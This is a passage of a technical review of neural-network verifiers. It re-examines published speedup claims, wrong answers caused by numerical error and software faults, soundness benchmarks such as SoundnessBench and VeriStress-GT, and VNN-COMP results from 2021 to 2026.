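BaBSR is 2.7 times faster than MIPplanet on the easy queries and slower on the hard ones. Some of this may be a real difference between the two methods, but sorting the queries by BaBSR's time would produce the same trend even if there were no difference. Lu and Kumar warned that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium queries are not comparable with those of other methods, and said that all the other numbers should be fair. However, BaBSR's mean time on the hard queries is not a fair comparison either, because it had to fall between 2,400 and 3,600 seconds however the other tools performed.

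The same problem affects the solved rates on the wide and deep networks. MIPplanet timed out on 74% of the wide-network queries and 61% of the deep-network queries, while BaBSR timed out on none, but the queries had been selected using BaBSR's own runs. Lu and Kumar's comparison with Neurify is even more one-sided. They ranked the Robust MNIST queries by BaBSR's time and took the 200 fastest, all of which BaBSR had solved within a minute. Neurify timed out on 183 of them with one core and a two-minute limit. The screening in the 2020 study is better evidence against Neurify because its queries had been selected using a third tool.

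The learned method's lead over BaBSR is more convincing. Its speedup is between 2.3 and 2.6 times in all three base groups, and the number of splits falls by a similar factor. The two methods differ only in how they choose splits, so their times should rise and fall together, which would make the effect in the invented case smaller here. However, the search that produced every query used BaBSR's running time as a guide, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. Choosing the queries with a third solver would have given a cleaner test.

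### Later use on graphics processors and in competition

*Fast and Complete* (2020) presented a verifier that computes bounds for hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. The paper reused Lu and Kumar's three networks, with the same images, values of ε and wrong labels. It gives the deep network 3,756 ReLUs, where Lu and Kumar give 6,756. The layer sizes add up to the larger number, with 2,048, 2,048, 2,048 and 512 units in the four convolutional layers and 100 in the next layer.

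Reusing the queries made comparison easier, but it also meant testing on queries selected with BaBSR. On the wide network, BaBSR made 843 splits on average. At one linear program per split and 4.9 seconds per program, this would take about 4,130 seconds, almost exactly its mean time of 4,137. The same calculation for the deep network gives about 4,000 seconds, against a mean of 4,016. Linear programs therefore account for nearly all of BaBSR's time on these queries, so a verifier that replaces them with quick bounds on a graphics processor can save an unusually large amount of time.

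A large speedup over BaBSR on these sets may be real, but it was measured on queries that BaBSR was slow to solve. At smaller values of ε, BaBSR may need to solve only one linear program, and the speedup could be very different. The sets are also a poor test of how fast a tool finds counterexamples, because Lu and Kumar discarded every query for which BaBSR found one.

Copying BaBSR's published times adds another source of error. Lu and Kumar ran 16 queries at a time, one per core, and noticed that Gurobi became much slower when more cores were busy, even though each run was limited to one thread. They reminded readers to allow for this when using their results.

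The annual verification competition later adopted the networks under the name OVAL, after the Oxford group. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* lists Marabou, ERAN, NNV and the Oxford group's own tool, also called OVAL, among the entrants on the oval21 set. The OVAL tool ranks ReLUs with a score computed from the dual problem, much as BaBSR does, and then tests some of the candidates more carefully before it splits. The competition allowed six hours for a whole set, enough for only six queries at the one-hour limit that Lu and Kumar used on the base network.

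The sets were still in use in 2025, when *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* tested a new verifier on 173 base, 196 wide and 143 deep queries, labelled OVAL21. The networks had the same numbers of ReLUs as Lu and Kumar's.

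## Wrong answers and what they did to the timings

Solved rates and speedups are meaningful only if the answers behind them are right. Running the network on a returned counterexample quickly confirms or refutes a SAT answer. A wrong UNSAT answer is usually detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and on hard queries the other tools often time out.

A wrong UNSAT can make a tool look much faster than it is. Suppose two tools each take 100 seconds on nine queries. On the tenth, the first tool times out at 7,200 seconds and the second wrongly returns UNSAT after one second. The totals are 8,100 and 901 seconds, so the second tool appears to be nine times faster and to have solved every query. The risk is greatest on queries that only the new tool finishes, because they raise its speedup most and there is no other answer to check against.

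### Reluplex's errors in the 2017 test

When two tools disagreed, Bunel and colleagues ran the network on the counterexample to decide which was right. They found three CollisionDetection queries on which Reluplex had returned UNSAT although the property was false. Reluplex's own code for evaluating the network confirmed that the other tools' counterexamples were valid.

The TwinStream properties are true by construction, so Bunel and colleagues didn't need a second tool to check Reluplex's answers. Reluplex wrongly returned SAT on 16 of the 27 networks with a margin of 0.01 and on one with a margin of 1. When they evaluated its counterexamples, again with Reluplex's own code, the counterexamples did not violate the properties. They reported the errors on both benchmarks to Reluplex's developers, who traced those on CollisionDetection to numerical instability. The 2017 draft gives the same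 cause for those on TwinStream.

Numerical instability means that small rounding errors grow over a long calculation and can push an answer either way. If the true minimum of an output is −0.001 and the errors raise the computed bound to 0.0005, the verifier discards a region that contains a counterexample and may return a wrong UNSAT.

Rounding can produce a wrong SAT on a twin network. Suppose each copy has 25 ReLUs in its last hidden layer, and each ReLU should equal its twin. If rounding lets every pair differ by 0.0005 and all the output weights are 1, the two copies can appear to differ by 0.0125. That exceeds a margin of 0.01, so the output seems to fall below zero. The differences would have to be 80 times larger to reach a margin of 1. This fits the draft, which reports 16 errors at the smallest margin, one at the middle margin and none at the largest.

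### How the errors entered the averages

Bunel and colleagues counted only correct answers as solved and entered each timeout as 7,200 seconds. They left out the 26 ACAS Xu queries that no tool solved. The ACAS Xu averages given earlier therefore cover the same 162 queries for both tools, not just the queries each tool solved.

The draft does not state what time was entered for a wrong answer, but the TwinStream averages show what it was. Reluplex solved 43 of the 81 queries and gave wrong answers on 17, which leaves 21. The draft mentions no other kind of failure, so these 21 presumably ran to the time limit.

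| Treatment of the 17 wrong answers | Reluplex's mean time on TwinStream (s) |
|---|---|
| Enter the time Reluplex took | 2,062, as published |
| Leave them out | 2,363 to 2,609 |
| Enter 7,200 seconds | 3,378 to 3,573 |

Only the first treatment can produce the published figure. That treatment gave Reluplex the lowest mean time of the four tools, ahead of the mixed-integer method (2,647 seconds) and Planet (2,879 seconds), even though both solved more queries than Reluplex. If the wrong answers had counted as timeouts, Reluplex would have come third.

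The effect could have been larger on CollisionDetection, where correct answers took about a second. At most 184 of the 500 properties are false (SAT), and Reluplex's published mean on these is 1.14 seconds. Counting its three errors as timeouts would have raised that mean to at least 117 seconds. Planet's speedup over Reluplex on SAT queries would then have risen from 2.3 to more than 230.

The later claim of "two orders of magnitude" over Reluplex avoids this problem because it compares times at the same solved rate, and a wrong answer never counts as solved. It also comes from ACAS Xu, where the 2017 draft reports no wrong answers. Still, the check on BaBSB's answers was weaker than the check on Reluplex's. BaBSB solved nearly every query, so it had a good chance of contradicting a wrong UNSAT from Reluplex, but Reluplex had no answer on at least 36 of the queries that BaBSB solved. BaB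 and reluBaB could have contradicted BaBSB on some of these, but both came from the same group as BaBSB and used the same relaxation.

Bunel and colleagues reported a memory fault in Planet to Ehlers and used the repaired version for every test, so their Planet results do not reflect the version he first released.

### How a large constant produces a false counterexample

Mixed-integer solvers can fail for a different reason. In the big-M encoding described earlier, a ReLU's output z and its yes/no variable δ must satisfy

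z ≤ Mδ

When δ is 0, z should be 0. But a solver working in floating point accepts any δ close enough to a whole number. If it tolerates an error of 0.00001 and M is 1,000,000, it can set δ to 0.00001, treat it as 0 and still let z reach 10. The result satisfies the encoded constraints but does not match any real run of the network. With M = 4, the same tolerance lets z reach only 0.00004.

This may explain why several of the mixed-integer variants that Bunel and colleagues later ran with Gurobi returned invalid counterexamples on CollisionDetection. The values of M in these variants came from computed bounds and were probably far below a million, but even M = 100 leaves an error of 0.001 at this tolerance, and many of the queries are decided by small margins.

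Bunel and colleagues counted wrong answers as unsolved, which lowers the mixed-integer baseline's solved rate. This does not affect their claimed speedup over Reluplex. A speedup over a mixed-integer solver would be easier to trust if the paper also reported how many counterexamples failed when run on the network.

### ReluVal's two missing networks

ReluVal's developers left networks 4-2 and 5-3 out of their property 2 results because Reluplex had returned false counterexamples for them. They stated that neither network has a real counterexample. If they were right, the 2017 Reluplex table contains at least one wrong SAT, because it lists only one of the 36 networks as UNSAT and the other 35 as SAT.

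Removing the two networks was reasonable, since a wrong answer gives no valid time for Reluplex, but it may have changed which tool was faster on property 2. Over the remaining 34 networks, ReluVal's total time was 6,177 seconds shorter than Reluplex's. At ReluVal's average time per network, the two missing networks would have added 6,897 seconds to its total. If Reluplex had returned its false counterexamples within 12 minutes in total, ReluVal would have been slower on property 2, and the paper could not have reported that ReluVal was faster on every property.

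The headline speedup of 200 would barely change whether Reluplex's two runs count as instant answers or as 24-hour timeouts. The weighted mean closest to it, 216, would fall to about 214 in either case. The ratio of total times, 8.5 in the published table, would be between 8.2 and 9.1.

ReluVal used outward rounding to protect against similar errors. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gives the example of a unit whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the computer keeps only seven decimal places, it stores both bounds as 0. After multiplication by a weight of 1,000, the computed range is still 0 to 0, but the true range is 0.00001 to 0.00002.

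Outward rounding always moves the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The stored range becomes 0 to 0.0000001, and after multiplication it is 0 to 0.0001. This range is wider than necessary, so ReluVal may have to split more often, but it contains the true range.

Outward rounding is safe only if it covers every step of the arithmetic. ReluVal uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lie 8 apart near 100,000,000. If a program adds 3 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0 instead of 3. Moving that 0 outward by the smallest possible step does not bring it near 3. ReluVal rounds each newly computed interval, but it leaves matrix multiplication to OpenBLAS, a general-purpose library. Each matrix product involves many additions, and the paper does not explain how rounding the result accounts for errors made inside the product.

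### Rounding errors as a means of attack

Someone could also build a network to exploit these errors. Here is an invented one with a single input x between 0 and 3:

v = max(x + 100,000,000, 0) − 100,000,000  
y = 1 − v

The property is that y is never negative. In exact arithmetic, v equals x, so y can be as low as −2 and the property is false. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removes x when it is added to 100,000,000, so v is always 0 and y is always 1. A verifier that uses 32-bit numbers without careful rounding would return UNSAT.

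Whether that answer is wrong in practice depends on how the network runs. A device that uses the same 32-bit arithmetic also gets y = 1, while one that uses 64-bit numbers gets −2 when x is 3. Two 32-bit devices can also get different results if they add the terms of a sum in a different order. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the network that a device runs, and a test on one device may not show what happens on another.

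Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) and Zombori and colleagues' *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) both exploit numerical error to attack verified networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) cites both as reasons to doubt the common assumption that a verifier's UNSAT answers are correct. The attacks are not evidence that any particular timing result from 2017 to 2020 was wrong, because nobody designed the networks used in those timing tests to deceive a verifier.

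### Proofs that a second program can check

An UNSAT answer would be as easy to trust as a SAT answer if it came with a checkable proof. Some verifiers now produce one with each verdict.

The toy query from the start of this report shows how such a proof can work. The verifier has to show that y = −|x₁ + x₂| never reaches −5 when both inputs lie between −2 and 2. It splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. In the part where the sum is positive, a counterexample would have to satisfy three constraints:

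x₁ ≤ 2  
x₂ ≤ 2  
x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5

Adding the first two constraints gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which contradicts the third. The proof for this part is a list of multipliers, here 1 for each constraint. A checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds the results and confirms the contradiction. It can use exact fractions, so it does not depend on the verifier's LP solver or its rounding. The other part is symmetric.

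Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some list of multipliers proves it. A branch-and-bound verifier could therefore store one such list for each part of the search space it discards. But a full proof could need millions of lists, since Reluplex made about three million splits in its 2017 ACAS Xu runs.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *SoundnessBench* that existing proof production works only with a specific verifier, so it cannot test the many tools that other groups have developed independently. Even a correct proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not show how the network behaves on a device that rounds.

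### Planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on queries whose correct answer is SAT but whose counterexamples are very hard to find. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of each region, while a second training objective kept the networks correct on any inputs an attack could find. They then attacked each region from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, ran a separate suite of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample in a region where an attack succeeded. This left 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks.

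Any tool that returns UNSAT on one of these queries must be wrong. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, three of the four verifiers they tested made such errors:

| Verifier | Type of network | Wrong UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ReLU splitting | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splitting | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, ReLU splitting | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
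| NeuralSAT, input splitting | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh units | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no such errors, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, although neither of them supports the vision transformers.

The errors on average pooling came from a fault in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used to compute their bounds, and not from rounding. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. On the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a window of three values that moves one place at a time gives the averages 2, 3 and 4, but moving it three places at a time gives only the 2. The library returned invalid bounds without a warning, and its developers have since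 fixed the fault.

This case also shows how comparing tools can fail. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are separate verifiers, but both gave the same wrong answer because of a library they share. A majority vote among these two and one correct tool would have picked the wrong answer.

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou returned UNSAT on every query in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no entrant found a counterexample. Those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The exact cause is still unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi.

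SoundnessBench found no wrong UNSAT answers on ordinary fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, the main kind used in the speedup claims of 2017 to 2020. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools tested are newer than the ones in those claims, and a verifier that times out cannot give a wrong answer. On the simplest convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT proved only 25% to 47.5% of the queries without planted counterexamples.

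### Known proofs in VeriStress-GT

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2026. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, generates queries that are true by construction, as TwinStream's were, but with many more designs. One design starts with a layer that cancels every permitted change to the input. For an input between 0.4 and 0.6, the function

1 + max(0.4 − x, 0) + max(x − 0.6, 0)

always equals 1. Whatever network follows receives a constant, so its prediction cannot change, however large it is.

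Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such queries, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Marabou wrongly returned SAT on five, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no such errors. The researchers attributed many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers failed when the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

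In a separate test on queries known to be false, they found a more serious fault in a popular verifier, which they did not name. To prove that an image of a 7 stays a 7, a verifier has to rule out nine other digits, and a counterexample for any one of them makes the answer SAT. This verifier's mixed-integer presolve, which runs before the main search, appeared to return the result for the last digit it checked. If it found a counterexample for "3" but none for "9", the last digit checked, it could wrongly return UNSAT. Such an answer could also look very fast, because it came before the main search. The developers have since corrected the fault.

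Some labels in VeriStress-GT are less certain than others. For 31 of the 225 queries, Troxell and colleagues calculated the smallest harmful change with a mixed-integer solver and a big-M encoding, so those labels may depend on the same kind of tolerance the team was testing. They set the permitted change as high as 99.99% of that value, which leaves little room for error. For another 22 queries, which use polynomial networks, they searched for a change of prediction from 50 random starting points, but such a search can miss a change that exists.

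This matters most for the eight SAT answers counted as wrong, since a valid counterexample would mean the verifier was right and the label was wrong. Running each network on the returned input in high-precision arithmetic would show whether the counterexample is valid, but Troxell and colleagues do not report doing this.

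## Retests under common rules since 2020

The main effort to compare verifiers under common rules is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. It covers only the tools that teams choose to enter, so it has directly retested few of the speedup claims from 2017 to 2020. Benchmarks with known answers can show whether a verifier's results are correct, but they don't test its speed.

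### How the competition changed the conditions

In the 2020 competition, each team ran its own tool and reported the results. When the organisers reused some of the queries a year later, the tools were faster and solved more of them. But *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* acknowledges that, because the 2020 teams had used different machines, the organisers could not tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

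From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon (AWS) servers. All the tools read the same file formats, ONNX for networks and VNNLIB for properties, so nobody had to write converters, which Bunel and colleagues had done in 2017. Each query had its own time limit.

The competition's servers cost about the same but have different hardware. In 2026 a team could choose 64 virtual processors without a graphics processor, or 32 with one. Bunel and colleagues had given every tool a single core, which comes closer to comparing algorithms. The competition measures what a user gets for a fixed hourly price and makes no allowance for tools that cannot use many cores at once.

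The organisers also measured each tool's startup time on trivial networks and subtracted it. In 2021 this was 0.2 seconds for Marabou and 6.1 seconds for α,β-CROWN. If both had taken another 0.5 seconds to settle a query, their uncorrected times would have been 0.7 and 6.6 seconds, and Marabou would have looked about nine times faster. ERAN started faster without the graphics processor than with it. When the organisers subtracted the correct startup time for each mode, ERAN's overall score rose from 581 to 643, moving it from just behind the OVAL tool to clearly ahead.

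The scoring has changed since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe the newer rules.

| Points per query | 2021 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 10 |
| Correct counterexample | 10, or 1 if a simple search also finds one | 10 |
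| Wrong answer | −100 | −150 |
| Timeout or "unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for fastest and second fastest | 2 and 1 | none |

On each set of queries, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportionally less. The overall score is the sum over all sets, so a tool that supports many kinds of network can outrank one that is better on a few.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a doubtful answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. In 2026 nnenum correctly answered 841 of 1,080 queries on a set of text classifiers, worth 8,410 points. Its 54 penalties reduced that total to 310 and lowered its score on the set from 78 to 3.

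The organisers have had difficulty deciding which answers are wrong. In 2021 tools did not have to supply counterexamples, so the main results counted an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others. The organisers later required counterexamples, but two tools could still both earn points for contradictory answers. In 2025, on the same set of text classifiers, α,β-CROWN received full credit for 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, while SobolBox, a tool that samples the network and can return UNSAT without a proof, received credit for 795 UNSAT answers. The two tools must therefore have earned points for opposite answers on at least 362 queries. Since 2026, a counterexample can count against another tool's proof only if it exactly violates the property when the organisers run the network on it.

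All three organisers of the 2021 competition also had a stake in its results. Bak entered nnenum, Johnson entered NNV, and Liu entered a toolbox called NV.jl. They published the scripts and results, and their tools came eighth, ninth and tenth overall.

### ACAS Xu in 2021

The competition's ACAS Xu set has 186 queries, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The time limit in 2021 was 116 seconds per query. The table shows the entrants most closely linked to the tools of 2017 to 2020.

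| Tool | Link to the earlier tools | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | same tool, updated | 138 | 47 | 185 |
| OVAL | from the Oxford group behind BaBSR | 138 | 47 | 185 |
| α,β-CROWN | team included authors of ReluVal, Neurify and Fast-Lin | 138 | 47 | 185 |
| Venus2 | successor to Venus | 138 | 46 | 184 |
| Marabou | successor to Reluplex, updated | 137 | 46 | 183 |
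| ERAN | same tool, updated | 125 | 46 | 171 |
| NV.jl | reimplements published algorithms | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| NNV | star sets, updated | 29 | 0 | 29 |

Reluplex had solved 79% of a nearly identical set in 2018 with two hours per query on one core. Five of these tools solved more than 98% in under two minutes, though on much more powerful machines.

Some gaps between tools were also smaller in the competition than developers had reported a year earlier. In Bak's 2020 tests on a laptop, nnenum solved every ACAS Xu query within ten minutes and Marabou solved 62%. In the competition, nnenum solved 185 of the 186 queries and Marabou solved 183. By then, Marabou tightened its bounds with a newer method and used Gurobi on some processors to solve a mixed-integer version of the query. The competition result therefore does not contradict Bak's timings of the older version.

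The ranking of Venus and Marabou reversed on one set of queries. Botoeva and colleagues had reported that Venus solved all 100 of their MNIST queries and Marabou none. On the competition's 90 MNIST queries, which used different networks and time limits of two to five minutes, Marabou solved 54 and Venus2 solved 47. The competition used newer versions of both tools, so it did not retest the programs in the original claim.

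nnenum scored highest on ACAS Xu only because of the speed bonus. It solved the same number of queries as OVAL, α,β-CROWN and another entrant called VeriNet, and without the bonus all four would have tied.

NNV received the bonus for the fastest time on every query it solved, but it solved only 16% of the set. The rules count any time under one second as one second, so NNV probably tied with other tools on easy queries. An average over solved queries alone would have made it look like one of the best tools in the competition.

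The results also include randgen, apparently a baseline program that tests random inputs. It found counterexamples for 28 of the 47 false properties, so more than half of the SAT queries on ACAS Xu need no verifier. A tool that samples random points before searching therefore gains a large advantage over one that does not. This supports the earlier suspicion that sampling explains part of the lead that Bunel and colleagues' methods had over Planet.

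Results on other sets were less even. The oval21 set contains 30 queries about the Oxford group's CIFAR-10 networks. OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 14 of them, Marabou solved 6 and nnenum solved 3. To choose the queries, the Oxford group found the largest change to each image at which a standard attack failed and the smallest at which a quick bound could not prove safety, then picked a size between the two. Lu and Kumar had chosen theirs by BaBSR's running time. The new method removes the bias described earlier, although OVAL's developers still designed the set.

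### The early tools in 2025 and 2026

Of the complete verifiers whose speedup claims date from 2017 to 2020, only NNV and nnenum competed under their own names in 2025 and 2026. Their results on the 186 ACAS Xu queries, with α,β-CROWN for comparison, were:

| Tool | Solved, 2021 | Solved, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Overall place, 2025 | Overall place, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 185 | 186 | 183 | 6th of 7 | 11th of 13 |
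| NNV | 29 | 110 | 177 | 5th of 7 | 5th of 13 |
| α,β-CROWN | 185 | 186 | 186 | 1st | 1st |

nnenum ranked low overall mainly because it took part in fewer sets and, in 2026, because of its penalties. It still solved more ACAS Xu queries than NNV every time, but NNV had closed most of the gap by 2026.

NNV's overall place in 2025 is also open to question. On a set of 200 CIFAR-100 image queries, it scored 100, with 190 proofs and no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same queries, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflict with them. These proofs may have come from a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which NNV's developers had added and recommended for larger networks. Under an alternative scoring that accepted counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance, NNV had 19 wrong answers and dropped behind nnenum.

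According to Kaulen and colleagues, the strongest tools have converged on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN combines ideas from 2017 and 2018 that have lasted better than the programs that first used them. It pairs quick bounds of the kind used in Fast-Lin and Neurify with the branch-and-bound search that Bunel and colleagues favoured, and uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks.

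Some of the early developers have also built new verifiers. Botoeva, first author on the Venus paper, entered one called Bright, which came seventh in 2026. Bak's group at Stony Brook entered nnenum and a second tool, Vibecheck, written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck came second overall and solved 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

Many ACAS Xu queries no longer help much in comparing the best tools. In 2026 three tools solved all 186. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that looks for counterexamples with a standard attack and then computes bounds without branching, solved 92. A speedup averaged over the whole set now includes many queries that need almost no search.

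### Speedups on single queries

Ladner and colleagues published times for individual queries, which make it possible to look again at Bak and colleagues' claim that nnenum was more than 100 times faster than NNV. On ACAS Xu network 2-9, the two tools took:

| Query | nnenum (s) | NNV (s) | Faster tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 77.5 | 35.0 | NNV, by 2.2 times |
| Property 3 | 0.02 | 18.0 | nnenum, by 900 times |

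The factor of 900 mostly reflects NNV's fixed overhead. NNV took about 18 seconds on even the easiest proofs, probably because it first tests sample inputs and sets up several stages of analysis. On property 1, which required substantial search, nnenum was faster on most networks, usually by a factor of less than 15, but NNV was faster on two.

A second comparison shows how much the speed ratio between two tools can change over time. Both competitions included property 2 on network 4-2, one of the harder queries in the set.

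| Tool | Time in 2021 (s) | Time in 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 6.4 | 67.9 |
| Venus2 | 10.5 | did not enter |
| OVAL | 62.5 | did not enter |
| α,β-CROWN | 64.8 | 3.9 |
| Marabou | timeout | did not enter |
| ERAN | timeout | did not enter |

nnenum was 10 times faster than α,β-CROWN in 2021 but 18 times slower in 2026. α,β-CROWN had gained five years of new techniques, but that cannot explain why nnenum itself took ten times longer than before. Bak had adjusted nnenum's limits on linear programs specifically for ACAS Xu in 2021, and a later version may have lost the benefit. The two tests may also have used different machines. A claim that nnenum is ten times faster than α,β-CROWN is therefore meaningful only with a version, a date and a list of settings.

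ReluVal's developers had stated that property 2 has no real counterexample on networks 4-2 and 5-3. The same data show that they were right about 4-2, where several tools proved the property in both years. But in 2026, seven tools received credit for a counterexample on 5-3. If the developers based their statement on a run of ReluVal, that run gave a wrong answer on 5-3. Of the 36 networks in the 2017 Reluplex table, the competition recorded 34 as SAT and 2 as UNSAT, so Reluplex appears to have been wrong on exactly one.

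The totals also imply that property 7 is false. Reluplex timed out on it in 2017, and ReluVal took 9,240 seconds. The competition recorded 47 false properties, of which properties 2, 3 and 4 account for 45 and property 8 for one. Reluplex had proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the remaining one must be property 7. At least five tools found a counterexample to it within the 116-second limit in 2026.

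### Reruns outside the competition

Liu, Arnon and colleagues reimplemented a wide range of published methods in Julia for the toolbox behind *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Using one language makes comparisons fairer by removing differences such as that between Reluplex in C++ and BaBSB in Python, but a reimplementation may be slower or less reliable than the original.

NV.jl, the competition entry adapted from this toolbox, solved 54 ACAS Xu queries in 2021, but its score of −23 on the set implies five wrong answers. Its description does not identify the algorithm it used, so the result is weak evidence about any particular method.

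Another approach is to keep the original programs and make them accept the same input. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer's *DNNV* (2021) is a framework that reads networks and properties, simplifies the networks and passes the queries to different verifiers. This removes much of the conversion work that made early comparisons rare, but the tools still differ in language, solver and settings.

The same team used DNNV to build DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples. In 2021 DNNF found 41 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, more than NNV and NV.jl combined. A complete verifier's speed on SAT queries should therefore be compared with that of a dedicated search tool as well as other verifiers.

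In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König and colleagues found that no single verifier was best. No verifier came first on every set in the 2021 competition either, with nnenum first on ACAS Xu, OVAL on two other sets and α,β-CROWN on the remaining six. By 2026 α,β-CROWN was first or joint first on 21 of the 24 sets in the main track. This does not refute König and colleagues' finding, because the competition uses different queries and tools, its scoring no longer rewards speed, and the entrants may have adapted their tools to each set.

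### How much of a speedup tuning can explain

Researchers at Leiden University measured how much faster verifiers run when only their settings are changed. They used automated configuration, in which a program tries many combinations of settings and keeps the fastest. This cut Venus's mean processor time by a factor of 2.97 on ACAS Xu and 7.26 on a set of MNIST queries. They also tried MIPVerify, but it could not solve most of the ACAS Xu queries within the time limit. That fits Bunel and colleagues' finding that their mixed-integer method solved fewer of these queries than Reluplex, and suggests that MIPVerify's claimed lead over Reluplex on MNIST may not extend to ACAS Xu.

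The Venus results give a rough way to discount a published speedup. If a paper compares its own tuned tool with a baseline run at default settings, and tuning could have made the baseline g times faster, the fair speedup is the published one divided by g. With g = 7.26, a speedup of 5 becomes 0.7, so the baseline would have been faster, and a speedup of 20 becomes 2.8.

On this evidence, tuning alone could explain a speedup of up to about 3 on ACAS Xu and about 7 on MNIST. Some of the published figures fall below these limits:

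- Venus was 4.5 times faster than NSVerify on MNIST, a smaller gain than the Leiden group got by tuning Venus itself.
- Venus was 1.2 times faster than Neurify on ACAS Xu.

Other reported speedups are much larger. Neurify's median speedup over ReluVal was 10x, which would still be 3.4x after dividing by 2.97. ReluVal's median speedup over Reluplex was 107x, which would be 36x after the same division.

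However, tuning is rarely the only difference between two tools, and the corrections multiply. If ReluVal also had 16 cores to Reluplex's one, its median speedup would fall from 36 to 2.3. A tenfold difference between LP solvers and a threefold gain from tuning would reduce BaBSB's hundredfold lead over Reluplex to about threefold. These cases are pessimistic, because the corrections probably do not all apply in full at once. But they suggest that a claimed speedup on ACAS Xu should exceed about 3 if only the settings differ, about 30 if the LP solvers differ too, and about 50 if instead one tool also has 16 cores and the other has one.

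The limits are uncertain because they come from a single verifier. Venus depends on a mixed-integer solver with many settings, so it may gain more from tuning than a simpler tool such as Fast-Lin. The gain also depends on how good the default settings were. Tuning matters less when researchers change only one part of their own tool, as Lu and Kumar did when they replaced BaBSR's splitting rule.

### The objection that entrants tune for each benchmark

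The competition still lets each team choose its tool's settings, and many teams use different ones for each set of queries. NNV's developers wrote that they "tailor the solver approach depending on the benchmark at hand", and PyRAT's developers described choosing different modes for different benchmarks. Critics can fairly object that the results show what a tool achieves when its own developers tune it, which an ordinary user may not be able to match.

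The tuning problem is worst on ACAS Xu. Teams have to fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, which helps when a set contains newly sampled images. But the ACAS Xu queries are the same every year, so a team can tune on the exact queries it will be scored on. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both suggest reducing tuning in future competitions.

Still, the competition treats the tools more evenly than most of the original papers did. In a paper, researchers usually run the baseline with default settings or a few suggestions from its developers. In the competition, every tool has someone who wants it to do well. This removes the most obvious bias against the baseline, although the effort is still unequal because some teams have more people and time.

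NeuralSAT's results suggest that heavy tuning is not essential. Its developers say that it needs no adjustment for individual benchmarks, and in the 2025 competition it came second overall and solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries.

### Which claims have had a direct rerun

A direct rerun means that someone who did not make the original claim ran both tools on the same queries. The table covers the 2021, 2025 and 2026 competitions and the tests described in earlier sections.

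| Original claim | Direct rerun in the competition | Closest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB 100 times faster than Reluplex | none | the same group tested both again in 2020 |
| ReluVal 200 times faster than Reluplex | none | Marabou's developers ran each against Marabou |
| Neurify 5,000 times faster than Reluplex | none | both timed out on every image query in the 2020 screening test |
| Neurify 20 times faster than ReluVal | none | none |
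| MIPVerify 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex | none | MIPVerify solved few ACAS Xu queries in the Leiden tests |
| Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip 10,000 times faster than Reluplex | none | none |
| Star sets 19 times faster than Reluplex | none | NNV took part, but Reluplex did not |
| nnenum more than 100 times faster than NNV | yes, with newer versions | single-query times from 2026 |
| Venus at least 10 times faster than Marabou | yes, with newer versions | none |
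| Venus at least 10 times faster than Neurify | none | Bak ran Neurify on ACAS Xu, but not Venus |

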